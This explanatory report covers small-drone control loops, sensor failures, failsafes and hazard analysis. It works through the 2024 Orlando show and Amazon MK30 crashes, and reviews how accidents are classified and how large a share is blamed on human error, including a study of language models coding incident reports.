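# Human-caused and sensor failures in small drones, and how hazard analysis can cover both

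## How a small drone is flown and what can go wrong

A small drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person flies or supervises from the ground. Fire services use them to search rivers, companies use them to inspect power lines, and many people fly them for fun. Their names in the technical literature include sUAS (small uncrewed aerial system), UAV and RPAS, and the weight limits vary by source. The word "system" fits because the aircraft depends on its ground equipment, software and crew, and an accident can begin in any of them.

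The most common type of small drone is the multicopter, which has several rotors and no wings. It is not naturally stable, so an onboard computer must use sensor readings to correct the speed of each motor many times a second. The operator controls the drone through that computer. In this report, an operator is anyone who plans, configures, flies or supervises the drone, and the remote pilot in command is the person legally responsible for the flight. A flight can go wrong because a sensor or other part breaks or gives wrong information, or because a person enters a wrong setting, sends the wrong command or reacts too late. Hazard analysis is used to identify in advance how these failures and errors could lead to harm.

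### From the stick to the motors

The flight controller consists of the onboard computer and its software. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) lists PX4 and ArduPilot among the most widely used open-source flight control programs. PX4's hardware overview lists the parts that work with the flight controller: sensors, electronic speed controllers that power the motors, a telemetry radio that links the drone to a computer on the ground, and a receiver for the pilot's handheld transmitter.

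Suppose a planned mission calls for the drone to move ten metres north. The mission software passes on a target position, and a chain of control loops turns it step by step into motor speeds. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* gives the order. The position loop multiplies the remaining distance by a constant to get a speed:

v = K × (target position − estimated position)

The software caps the requested speed at a set limit. The velocity loop compares the result with the drone's estimated speed and outputs an acceleration, which the software converts into a tilt angle and a thrust level. The attitude loop turns the tilt error into a rotation rate, and the rate loop works out the turning force needed to reach that rate. Finally, the mixer, also known as control allocation, translates thrust and turning force into a command for each motor. PX4 makes this step specific to the airframe because the result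 depends on where the motors sit. When the motors cannot deliver everything at once, the software prioritizes height. If T is the maximum thrust and Tz is the vertical part, the horizontal part can be at most √(T² − Tz²).

A pilot's stick input enters the same chain at a point that depends on the flight mode. In every mode, the loops compare a target with an estimate, so if the estimate is wrong, they can all work as designed and still fly the drone into a wall.

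### From the sensors to the estimate

A program called a state estimator combines sensor readings to estimate the drone's position, speed and attitude (its orientation in the air). The PX4 autopilot uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that gives less weight to more uncertain measurements.

One GPS reading shows how it works. The inertial sensors report far more often than the GPS receiver, and the filter uses them to predict how the drone has moved. The GPS reading arrives late, so the filter stores the inertial data and compares the reading with its prediction for the moment of measurement. The gap between the two is the innovation, a kind of residual. In one dimension, the filter rejects the reading if

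|measured − predicted| > g × √(prediction variance + measurement variance)

where g is a number of standard deviations that the operator can change. If the reading passes, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it. Rejection carries a danger of its own. When it goes on long enough, the filter may reset its estimate to match the sensor, which is right if the estimate had drifted and wrong if the sensor was at fault.

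The five common types of sensor go wrong in different ways, most of which ArduPilot's *Diagnosing some common problems using Logs* and PX4's account of its filter describe:

- GPS measures position and speed from satellite signals, and it typically fails by losing them or by jumping to a false position, after which a drone in an automatic mode may fly aggressively to correct an error that does not exist.
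- The compass measures the Earth's magnetic field to give a heading, and current in nearby motors and wiring distorts it, so that the drone circles or flies off in the wrong direction.
- The barometer measures air pressure as a guide to height, and it drifts with the weather and with its own temperature and misreads in the wash of the rotors.
- Inertial sensors measure rotation and acceleration, and heavy vibration corrupts them until the height estimate drifts and the drone may shoot upwards.
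- Lidar, a laser range finder, measures the distance to whatever lies below, and it fails when no reflection returns, when a payload blocks the beam or when treetops make the distance jump about.

A drone can handle a missing sensor reading more easily than a wrong one. By default, PX4 runs a single filter and chooses which sensors' data to send to it. This protects against a sensor that stops sending data, but not against one whose errors are too large for the filter and the control loops to absorb. If the drone carries spare sensors, the operator can run several filters at once, one for each pairing of inertial unit and compass, so two of each make four filters. PX4 then uses the most consistent one.

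People cause some of these sensor failures. According to ArduPilot's guidance, vibration below 30 m/s² is normally acceptable, but levels above 60 m/s² nearly always disrupt position or height hold. Better mounting often fixes the problem. Compass interference can also be caused by a person, for example by placing the compass next to a power cable. *RESAM* (Al Islam, Ma and colleagues, 2022) sorted problems from the ArduPilot and PX4 forums by type and counted 43 cases of mechanical failure, 41 of excessive vibration, 24 of compass interference and 13 of GPS failure. The study searched for several of those terms by name and kept only posts with a clear diagnosis, so the counts are a better guide to what puzzles pilots than to how often drones crash.

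### Three flight modes

The flight mode settles how much of the control chain runs and what the sticks do. Three of PX4's modes show the range.

In Stabilized mode, the roll and pitch sticks set the drone's tilt angle, and the drone levels itself when the pilot lets go of them. The mode doesn't hold position or height, so the drone drifts with the wind. According to PX4's *Manual/Stabilized Mode (Multicopter)*, the throttle input goes directly to control allocation. With the usual settings, the throttle stick gives hover thrust at its midpoint and less thrust below it.

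Position mode adds the outer loops. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* compares the roll and pitch sticks in this mode to a car's accelerator; when the pilot releases them, the drone brakes to a stop and stays there, even in wind. The throttle stick sets the speed of climb or descent. This mode is the easiest for the pilot, but it depends more on sensors because it needs a valid position estimate. ArduPilot has a similar mode called Loiter, and its *Loiter Mode* lists a good GPS lock, low magnetic interference and low vibration as conditions for it to work well.

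In offboard mode, a program outside the flight controller steers the drone, often from a second computer aboard. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, that program must send a "proof of life" signal twice a second, and if the signal stops for too long, PX4 leaves the mode and starts a failsafe. With ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, the proof of life and the steering commands travel separately, so no failsafe starts if the program stops sending commands but keeps sending the proof of life. The pilot can retake control by switching modes. In recent versions, moving the stick sharply also works (by default, half its travel in about half a second), but holding it still in any position does not.

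Lowering the throttle stick all the way produces almost no thrust in Stabilized mode, causes a controlled descent in Position mode, and has no effect in Offboard mode.

### Failsafes, geofences and the handover to a person

A failsafe is an automatic response to a problem such as a lost radio link or a low battery. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists the possible actions from least to most severe: warning the pilot, hovering, returning to the launch point, landing, stopping the motors, and flight termination, which switches off all control and can release a parachute. If several failsafes trigger together, the drone takes the most severe action. Most failsafes begin with a few seconds of hovering so that the pilot can notice and step in. Moving the sticks during that hover does not cancel the failsafe; the pilot has to change the flight mode. A pilot who is used to taking over from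 Offboard mode by moving the sticks could waste those seconds trying to do the same.

Much of this protection depends on settings. For example, PX4 can send a drone home when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return. For a battery that PX4 measures itself, this calculation needs the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. If the operator never enters it, the function never triggers and no warning appears. The only battery failsafe left is a cruder one based on the percentage of charge.

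Geofences, which are programmed boundaries, have a similar limitation. The simplest is a cylinder around the launch point, and the autopilot responds only after the drone has crossed it. The development version of PX4 adds an inner fence for places where the drone must not cross the outer one, but it is off until the operator sets a margin. The margin must be at least the stopping distance, v²/2a, where v is the top speed and a is the deceleration under braking. At 10 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s², that is 10 metres, without any allowance for a tailwind or position error.

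The mission software may have failsafes too. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, the application is set to react after 20 seconds without a signal, and the flight controller beneath it after 60. This gives the application time to recover the mission first, but it also means that two sets of rules govern the same event.

Some failsafes leave the pilot with more of the flying to do. If a multicopter in Position mode loses its position estimate while the pilot's transmitter still works, PX4 drops to Altitude mode, which holds height only, or to Stabilized mode if the height estimate has gone as well. The drone begins to drift, and the pilot may not have noticed the mode change, as happened in a 2020 crash that Chambers and colleagues cite. The arm/disarm switch also works differently in Stabilized mode, where it stops the motors in mid-air, whereas in Position mode PX4 ignores it until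 the drone has landed. According to ArduPilot's guidance on reading logs, a failsafe is often the cause when users complain that a copter stopped responding to them.

### People in the loop and on the loop

A person in the loop flies the drone or makes each important decision, while a person on the loop sets the goals, watches, and intervenes when necessary. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) illustrates the second arrangement with a river rescue in which several drones search by themselves. When a drone detects a possible victim, it starts tracking, and a human commander confirms or rejects the sighting. Supervisors can also change what a drone is allowed to do, including whether it may fly home when its battery is low. In a man-overboard search, the system might switch off the automatic return so that a drone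 that can float lands beside the victim and serves as a beacon, and a person might have reasons to switch it on again.

Supervising a drone takes less handling than flying it, but the supervisor has to know what the drone is doing, why, and what it will do next. One person can switch between the two roles within a second. For example, a pilot who has watched an automatic mission for ten minutes has to fly as soon as they flip the mode switch.

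A human interaction point is any point where a person's action or inaction can create or worsen a hazard. The first ones come well before take-off, as operators plan the route, set the fences and failsafes, calibrate the compass, charge the battery and arm the motors. Someone must also check that the drone appears in the right place on the map, because at start-up PX4 has no earlier position to compare with a false GPS reading.

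While the drone is in the air, people steer it, change modes, respond to warnings, decide whether to override failsafes, and confirm what the drone has detected. As a last resort, they can use a kill switch, which makes the drone fall.

After landing, remote pilots disarm the drone, inspect it, read the flight log and decide what to repair or adjust. Al Islam and colleagues found that many pilots, often hobbyists, struggle to interpret their logs. The warnings can also mislead. One forum user was afraid to arm a drone that warned of poor GPS precision, a disparity in altitude and an unhealthy gyroscope. The forum's experts traced the trouble to the power supply. A pilot who took the warnings literally would have replaced a working GPS receiver and left the power problem unfixed.

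### Fault, failure, hazard and accident

A hazard analysis needs to distinguish four terms, which a single mishap can illustrate. A drone is flying an automatic mission above a park. The pilot is holding the transmitter, and its throttle stick has been at the bottom since before take-off. The pilot switches to Stabilized mode to get a closer look at something. The motors slow almost to a stop, and the drone drops.

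A fault is a defect or wrong condition in the system, including a control set in the wrong position. Here the fault is the low throttle stick, which did no harm while the autopilot was flying the mission. A failure occurs when the system stops doing what it should, in this case holding its height. The hazard is the resulting state, a drone falling towards a place where people may be standing. The accident is the harm itself, when the drone hits someone. One step does not always lead to the next, so a pilot who raises the stick in time has had a failure and a hazard but no accident. The same terms apply to a broken or badly placed part. A compass too close to a power cable is a fault, a false heading is a failure, a drone flying off towards a road is a hazard, and a collision with a car is an accident.

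Chambers and colleagues use a wrong throttle position when the pilot takes over as their example of a hazard from human error. In a thread on ArduPilot's forum, *Protecting against pilot error when switching to stabilize with the throttle down*, one user wrote that many pilots had crashed this way and wondered whether the flight controller should block the switch. This is one person's impression and doesn't show how often such crashes happen. PX4's listed conditions for entering Stabilized mode include valid estimates of rotation and attitude and a working stick input, but not throttle position.

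Testing each part of the crashed drone would reveal no fault. The sensors gave true readings, the estimator combined them correctly, and the motors turned at the speed the stick commanded. Listing the components in advance and working out how each could break would have missed this crash, because it came from a combination of a person, a mode and a stick position that were each harmless alone. Analysts need to find such combinations as reliably as they find the ways a compass can fail.

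## Deciding whether a failure was human, sensor or design

Analysts learn what to look for partly from past accidents, which have often already been labelled as, for example, "pilot error" or "sensor failure". The label affects the repair, since a company will probably retrain the pilot if it blames pilot error and change the sensor if it blames sensor failure. Two American accidents, five days apart in December 2024, show how the label can change while the facts stay the same.

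### A drone show in Orlando

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements put on a holiday light show with 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Drones collided shortly after take-off and began to fall. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), he needed open-heart surgery.

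The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a hurried set-up for a drone show. At first, about five drones did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before the show, and then rebooted the whole fleet. Two drones still showed a problem, so the crew removed them. At lift-off, the drones did not rise in even layers as they should have. The crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was out of place.

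The company reviewed the flight logs and found two more errors. The show's heading was 7 degrees off, which brought the geofence too close to the audience, and the fence had a margin of 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

By September 2026, the NTSB had concluded that the probable cause was the remote pilot in command's failure to place the show's centre over the spot where the drones stood, according to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news account of the final findings. The centre point in the software was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several of them crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. WDBO does not say whether the other two were the ones the crew removed. It also does not mention the unsent file, so the file's role is less clear than it first seemed.

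The misalignment also moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. A small error in heading can do this because its effect grows with distance. Rotating a layout by an angle θ moves a point at distance r from the pivot by

2r × sin(θ/2)

At 7 degrees, a drone 150 metres from the pivot ends up about 18 metres from where it should be.

The company had cut its standard fence margin from 5 metres to 1 just 12 days before the show, and the pilot had not updated the laptop. The NTSB considered the wider margin less safe, presumably because a stray drone could travel further before triggering the fence. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for independently checking the critical settings before launch.

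### Two test flights at Pendleton

Five days earlier, Amazon was testing its MK30 delivery drone at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 has six propellers and takes off, flies and lands by itself. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes two crashes there. One drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to the landing pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut the power to its propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Faulty lidar readings had caused the software to register the drones as being on the ground, where stopping the propellers would have been correct.

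RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's record of one of the crashes. The crash injured nobody. The probable cause was a wrong altitude indication that came from a recent software update and led to the loss of engine power.

Accounts agree that the trouble followed the software update but conflict on the weather. Bloomberg reported light rain and attributed to the NTSB a finding that the update had made the lidar more prone to error in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states, citing the NTSB's final report, that there was no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's copy of the record lists visual meteorological conditions, but that category depends on visibility and distance from cloud, so it does not rule out light rain. The dispute is unresolved, and it matters for the repair because an update that fails in rain calls for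 tests in wet conditions, whereas one that fails in dry air has a more basic fault.

A second dispute concerns the MK30's lack of squat switches, metal prongs under the body that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. Its predecessor, the MK27, had two. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. On that logic, a false lidar reading in mid-air would not have registered as a landing, because neither switch would have been pressed. Three people familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that a backup of this kind might have prevented the crashes.

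Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. The company said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than the MK27, and that regulators had reviewed the design. It later said it was using several sensor inputs so that a stray lidar reading could not cause an accident.

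The voting argument is sound within limits, but it relies on one person's description of an older aircraft. A switch can also jam, and a jammed switch together with a false lidar reading would have won the vote. An analysis of Pendleton should include the missing switches as a possible lost safeguard, not as an established cause.

### How the label changes

One way to classify an accident is by its initiating event. El Safany and Bromfield (2025) did this with British accident reports in *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*. They took the first event that led to an accident as its cause, whether or not anyone had dealt with it, and treated everything after it as a contributory factor. An analyst using this rule still has to decide which event started the sequence.

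How an analyst classifies an accident can depend on which event they treat as its start. One who traces the Orlando accident to the wrong centre point will file it under operator error. One who thinks the network trouble distracted the crew and made them forget the flight-path file could file it under communications failure. Another might go back 12 days to the change in the geofence standard and blame the company for not making sure the new value reached every laptop. Similarly, the Pendleton crash is a sensor failure if the analyst starts with the lidar reading, the first thing to go wrong in flight, but a design error if they start with the earlier software update.

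Classifying by contributory factors is less sensitive to the starting point, since the analyst lists everything that contributed to the accident. For Orlando, the list includes the wrong centre and heading, the outdated fence setting and the lack of a second check. The analyst can also distinguish the errors by their effects. The wrong centre explains why drones collided, while the heading and fence setting help explain how close the falling drones were to people. Correcting only the heading would probably have moved the collisions further from the crowd without preventing them.

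An analyst can also ask who could have prevented the accident. The pilot could have prevented the Orlando accident, but so could a colleague who checked the settings or managers who required such a check. The show software's developers could, in principle, have made it refuse to launch a fleet with mismatched settings. At Pendleton, the obvious candidates are the engineers who wrote, tested and approved the update. Someone supervising the flights may also have been able to keep the second drone from landing in the four minutes after the first crash, but the published accounts do not say.

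The Pendleton crash was both a sensor failure and a design error. "Sensor failure" refers to what the flight controller received, and "design error" to why it received it. People wrote the update, but no operator error caused the crash. Counting design errors together with operator errors will give a much higher figure for human error, and that figure will be less useful for judging whether pilots need better training.

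### What kind of human error, and how bad a failure

Once an analyst has found an operator's error, the usual next step is to sort it by what the person intended. The standard categories come largely from the psychologist James Reason:

- A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly, such as typing a wrong digit in a coordinate.
- A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to send a file.
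- A mistake is a plan that was wrong from the start, even if the person carried it out perfectly.
- A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, which need not involve any wish to do harm.

The old fence setting at Orlando could be any of the last three. If the pilot knew about the new standard but forgot to enter it, that was a lapse. If he believed 5 metres was still correct, it was a mistake, and if he knew the rule and chose to leave the old value in place, it was a violation. The laptop would have shown the same number in each case, but the remedies differ. A checklist helps someone who forgets, but it helps someone who was never told about the change only if it includes the new value.

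To tell the categories apart, an investigator must learn what the person knew and intended, usually from an interview, because flight logs record only what the person did. The scheme also does not cover broken equipment or a company's decisions, so it can make the entry "operator error" more specific but cannot show whether that entry was correct.

Another scheme, from Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy's research on ground robots, sorts failures by their effect on the mission. A terminal failure ends the mission, and a non-terminal failure reduces the robot's ability to carry it out. Both Pendleton failures were terminal. Orlando is harder to classify because about 48 drones fell or went missing but the rest finished the show. The failure was terminal for each fallen drone but not for the fleet.

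This scheme is useful for assessing a robot's reliability, but it does not record harm. A child needed heart surgery in Orlando although the show went on, whereas nobody was hurt at Pendleton, where both missions ended. A safety analysis therefore needs to record severity separately.

### HFACS and the Accident Route Matrix

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) takes the analyst beyond the person at the controls. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed it for aviation from Reason's theory that weaknesses in an organization set people up to make errors. The US Department of Defense maintains a version with 18 categories on four levels:

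1. Unsafe acts cover errors of performance, errors of judgement and deliberate deviations.
2. Preconditions cover the person's mental and physical state, the physical and technological environment, teamwork and training.
3. Unsafe supervision covers poor planning, weak oversight and supervisors who tolerate or commit deviations.
4. Organizational influences cover culture, procedures, resources and training programmes.

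An analyst coding the Orlando accident would put the wrong centre and heading on the first level. Time pressure is a likely precondition, since Sky Elements responded to the accident by allowing more time on site. The lack of an independent check could go on the third or fourth level, depending on whether the analyst sees it as a supervisor's omission or a gap in company procedure. Careful analysts could disagree about the level, but they would all record the missing check, which an analyst who stopped at "pilot error" would leave out.

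Pendleton fits HFACS badly. No pilot did anything unsafe in flight, so the first level stays empty unless the analyst treats the engineers as the people who acted. El Safany and Bromfield object that HFACS covers only human factors and leaves out automation, manufacturing faults and communication failures, which matter greatly for a highly automated aircraft. Their objection is slightly too strong for the current military version, which includes the technological environment. But that version still treats equipment as a condition that shaped somebody's act, and a drone that misreads its own height can crash without any such act.

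El Safany and Bromfield compared HFACS with two alternatives. One of them, AcciMap, is a diagram in which the analyst draws the events and decisions behind an accident on six levels and connects them. They tried it on the crash of a DJI Inspire 2 and found that it captured the detail well. But AcciMap has no fixed categories, so it would be hard to compare the diagrams for sixty accidents or count the causes in them.

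They preferred the Accident Route Matrix, which other researchers had created by adapting HFACS to military accidents. Its vertical axis uses the upper levels of HFACS and adds equipment and the environment. Its horizontal axis is time. A further part, hazard management, records how the pilot responded and whether the aircraft recovered. El Safany and Bromfield proposed a version for drones.

For Orlando, the matrix would start with the company's change to the fence margin, 12 days before the show. The wrong centre, the wrong heading and the outdated laptop would follow in the operator's row. The network trouble would appear in the equipment row shortly before launch, and the collisions after it. Under hazard management, the analyst would enter the pilot's decision to let the remaining drones carry on. He judged this safer than pausing the show and recovering drones in mid-air, and those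 drones landed without further trouble. HFACS would have no obvious place for his decision because it was not an error.

Most entries in the Pendleton matrix would be in the equipment row, starting with the software update, then the false reading, then the loss of power. The entry under hazard management would be short because a supervisor would have almost no time to notice the problem and act. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from 66 metres reaches the ground after √(2 × 66 / 9.8), or about 3.7 seconds.

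The matrix omits some of the detail in an AcciMap, as El Safany and Bromfield acknowledge. Analysts may also add or remove parts of the diagram, and two matrices with different rows are harder to compare. The timeline can also mislead readers about causes. For Orlando, it would show the network trouble shortly before the drones launched without the final flight paths, and a reader might conclude that the first caused the second, which the published findings do not establish.

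### Letting a language model assign the categories

Experts take a long time to code accidents by hand, and most minor drone incidents never get a full investigation. In 2025, researchers tested whether large language models could assign HFACS categories directly from written incident reports. They used drone reports that pilots and others had voluntarily submitted to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Five specialists coded the reports under all 18 categories, and the researchers compared seven models' codes with the specialists' codes on a sample of 200 reports, for a total of 3,600 decisions per model.

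The researchers prompted the model to analyze a report one level at a time, starting with the operator's unsafe acts, then the preconditions for those acts, and then supervision and the organization. For each category, the model had to cite evidence from the text and give a confidence level. A program then checked that its answers were consistent across levels, and the system passed doubtful cases to a person.

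The best set-up had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.82. In other words, about 71% of the categories that it assigned matched the specialists' codes, and it found about 82% of the categories that the specialists had assigned. The F1 score combines the two figures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.76

Average F1 ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across the models and set-ups. The researchers also reported accuracy above 93% for some categories, but accuracy overstates a model's performance when a category is rare. If a factor appears in 5% of reports, a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time and never finds the factor. F1 is the better guide, and at 0.76 the output is useful for deciding which reports an expert should read first. It is not good enough to produce accident statistics unchecked, because more than a quarter of the assigned labels were wrong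 by the specialists' standard.

Newer models would probably score higher, but they could not recover facts missing from the reports. A pilot may not know about, or may not mention, the company's decisions or the history of a software update. The specialists worked from the same reports, so a high score means that the model's conclusions match theirs, but both could be wrong about the true cause.

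The choice of reports also makes it harder to separate human from sensor failures. The researchers kept only reports with enough detail for a human-factors analysis, and 583 of the 586 in the full collection had at least one human factor. A test on these reports cannot show whether a model would recognize an accident like Pendleton, where the right answer for the operator is "no error".

### Recording several causes for each event

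In January 2026, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) said that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence", and that many things have to go wrong before an accident occurs. Eight months later, news accounts of the Orlando findings gave the pilot's failure to position the show as the probable cause. The two accounts are compatible because the investigators also recorded the missing check and the outdated setting. But a database that allows only one cause per accident would include the pilot's error and omit these other factors.

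The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) considered several causes of a drone show accident at Docklands in Melbourne, where wind was the hazard. The ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* explains that the operating company had no system to ensure that all its pilots could use every feature of the ground control software. The software also could not actively alert a pilot when the wind exceeded the limit. The company improved its training and began to require two approved pilots at every show, and the manufacturer said that it was considering an alert. If the investigators had attributed the accident only to pilot error, the manufacturer would have had less reason to consider an alert.

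The rule for a hazard analysis is to record several causes for each event and never only one. To keep the list from growing without end, the analyst can include a factor only if the accident would probably not have happened, or would have done less harm, had that factor been different. Disputed factors stay on the list with a note of the dispute. The two accidents of December 2024 would then produce a record like this:

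| Accident | Factor | Kind | Who could have acted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando | Show centre 5 metres off | Operator | Pilot | Probable cause in the final findings |
| Orlando | Heading 7 degrees off | Operator | Pilot | Preliminary and final findings |
| Orlando | Fence margin not updated | Operator, organization | Pilot, managers | Preliminary and final findings |
| Orlando | Final flight paths not sent | Operator | Crew | Preliminary findings; role unclear |
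| Orlando | No independent check | Organization | Managers | Final findings |
| Pendleton | Lidar falsely indicated a landing | Sensor | Engineers | Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents |
| Pendleton | Faulty software update | Design | Engineers | Probable cause |
| Pendleton | Rain | Environment | Test planners | Disputed |
| Pendleton | No squat switches | Design | Engineers | Removal reported; effect disputed |

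Each row can then have its own safeguard, and a reader who disagrees with one entry can change it without reclassifying the whole accident. When analysts add up such records, they should count an accident once under every kind of cause that contributed to it, so the percentages will total more than 100. They should also state separately which event they treated as the first. In this small sample, operators, sensors and design each contributed to half of the accidents.

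## What the records show about human and sensor causes

Two accidents are too few to show how often people or sensors cause small drones to fail. Researchers who examined larger collections attributed between 6% and about two-thirds of accidents to human error. A widely repeated claim puts the share as high as 85%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the aircraft studied, the kinds of accident and the way researchers counted human causes.

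### The claim of 65% to 85%

Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) state in *HIFuzz* that humans contribute to 65% to 85% of accidents involving cyber-physical systems (machines that software controls), a class that includes small drones. They cite four works for this figure. Three are *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report on safety in health care; a chapter on human error in aviation operations, from a book that predates the small-drone industry; and a paper on a platform for simulating how people interact with cyber-physical systems. Only the other one, from 2021, has small drones in its title, and it presents a method of hazard analysis rather than a count of accidents.

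Studies of crewed aircraft report a similar range. *Intervention Strategies*, a text on human error that NASA hosts, cites a 1987 study that attributed about 70% of jet airliner losses worldwide to crew error. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives 70% to 80% for crewed aircraft in general.

These figures may not hold for drones, because the human share of accidents depends on how reliable the equipment is as well as on how careful the people are. Suppose that, over a certain amount of flying, pilots cause 7 accidents and equipment failures cause 3. The human share is 70%. If the equipment were ten times less reliable and the pilots no different, equipment failures would cause 30 accidents, and the human share would drop to 7 out of 37, or 19%. Williams cites a Defense Department finding that manufacturers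 of unmanned aircraft prioritize saving money more than makers of crewed aircraft do, which leads to choices such as wooden propellers and poorer waterproofing.

One 65% figure for unmanned aircraft is a share of causal factors rather than accidents. Researchers coded 68 accidents with HFACS, found 287 causal factors, and associated 65% of them with people. With about four factors per accident, the share of accidents involving people could be almost anything above a certain minimum. The claim of 65% to 85% may be true of some fleets, but no source for it counted small-drone accidents, so an analyst should not use it as a probability for small drones.

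### Military aircraft

The US armed forces kept the first large sets of records on unmanned aircraft. Adams (2005) reported in Aviation Today that a 2003 Defense Department study found human error in 17% of mishaps, while other studies found it in 34% to 51%. A later Air Force study covered 221 accidents across the services from 1994 to 2003 and found human factors in 133 of them, or 60.2%.

These studies covered similar fleets over similar years, so pilots in one sample are unlikely to have been three times as error-prone as those in another. The difference probably comes more from the studies' methods. The Air Force researchers reanalyzed existing data with HFACS, which has coders look beyond the pilot to supervision and organization, so they find a human factor more often.

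Williams separated the accidents by aircraft type. Many records described an accident in a single sentence, so the classification relied partly on the opinions of safety-centre staff and on Williams's judgement. An accident could go into several categories. Errors by maintenance staff had their own category, separate from "human factors".

| Aircraft | Approximate weight | Accidents | With a human factor | With an aircraft failure |
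|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 150 kg | 24 | 21% | 67% |
| Pioneer | 205 kg | 239 | 28% | 65% |
| Hunter | 725 kg | 32 | 47% | 50% |
| Predator | 1,020 kg or more | 12 | 67% | 42% |
| Global Hawk | 12,130 kg | 3 | 33% | 33% |

The summary of Williams's report gives the top of the human range as 68%, but 8 out of 12 Predator accidents is 67%.

The Hunter had a larger share of accidents with a human factor than the Shadow because its pilots flew the take-off and landing by eye. The pilot stood beside the runway and used a controller like those for hobby aircraft. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right on the sticks were reversed. Ten of the 15 Hunter accidents with a human factor involved errors in take-off or landing. Without those ten, the human share would be 5 out of 22, or 23%, close to the Shadow's 21%.

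The Shadow used a launcher and an automatic landing system, so its pilots could not make the same takeoff and landing errors. But the landing system failed in 6 of the Shadow's 24 accidents. Automation had replaced one kind of human error with a kind of technical failure. This lowered the share of accidents with human causes, but it does not show that the aircraft was safer.

The Global Hawk figure depends on how Williams classified one accident. A bug in the mission-planning software had put a taxi speed of 155 knots (287 km/h) into the plan. The crew, unaware of this, told the aircraft to taxi, and it ran off the runway. Williams counted this under human factors because the planning process was so complicated. Another analyst could call it a design error, which would lower the Global Hawk's human share from 33% to zero.

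"Human error" in these records often covers more than pilot error. The US Army's Aeromedical Research Laboratory, USAARL (2004), examined 18 accidents that involved human error, out of a sample of 56. About 61% of the 18 involved individual failures. According to Williams's account of the same work, 44% involved inadequate standards and 33% involved leadership failures, neither of which would be corrected by retraining the pilots.

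The share of mishaps attributed to human error can also change over time for a single type of aircraft. Koch (2021), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, an article from the US Army Combat Readiness Center, reports that human error accounted for 17% of Shadow mishaps over three years and 40% over the next three, through fiscal 2021. For the larger Gray Eagle, the average was 41% over five years. In one example, a crew launched an aircraft in the wrong flight mode and it pitched down immediately after take-off. Equipment failures still caused most of the Army's mishaps. But Koch writes that most mishaps almost always involve some failure of standards or leadership. Counting every such failure as human error would raise the human share far above 40%.

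In the most recent study of larger aircraft, *Over a decade of UAV incidents*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2024) collected reports on 77 mishaps from nine investigation organizations, covering 12 years up to 2024. They found a human factor in 42 of them (55%). Poor decisions were common and tended to occur alongside problems with the technology around the operator or the operator's state of mind.

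All these aircraft are much bigger than the drones that inspect power lines or film weddings. The lightest in Williams's table weighs 15 times as much as a 10 kg drone. The records can show how design and accident coding affect the share of accidents attributed to human causes, but they are weak evidence of how large that share is for small drones.

### British and other civil accidents

El Safany and Bromfield's study is a better match for small drones, since 83% of the drones in it weighed less than 10 kg. It used 64 reports from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, covering April 2015 to July 2021. In 60 of the 64 events, the operator or the automation lost control of the drone in flight.

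Under the first-event rule, design and manufacturing faults caused 22 accidents (34%). Loss of battery power and automation failures caused 14% each, and communication failures caused 8%. Operator error caused only four accidents (6%).

Operator error also made up 14% of the 81 contributory factors, or about 11. Those 11 accidents may include some of the four that began with an operator's error, so operator error played a recorded part in 11 to 15 of the 64 accidents. That is 17% to 23%, or about three to four times the figure for causes alone.

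Even this range may leave out some human errors. In 55% of the accidents, the operator did not try to recover the drone. El Safany and Bromfield explain that operators had too little time, lost sight of the drone, or did not recognize the loss of control because no warning appeared. An operator who had no time to act made no error, but one who lost sight of the drone may have flown it too far away. Failing to recognize a loss of control could be the operator's error, a design error in the warnings, or both. If many of the 35 accidents happened because operators lost sight of the drone or did not recognize the loss of control, people contributed to more accidents than the coding shows.

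When operators tried to recover a drone, most switched to manual control or used the return-to-home function or the kill switch. Operators recovered only three of the 60 drones that went out of control, so an analysis should not assume that a pilot who takes over will usually save the aircraft.

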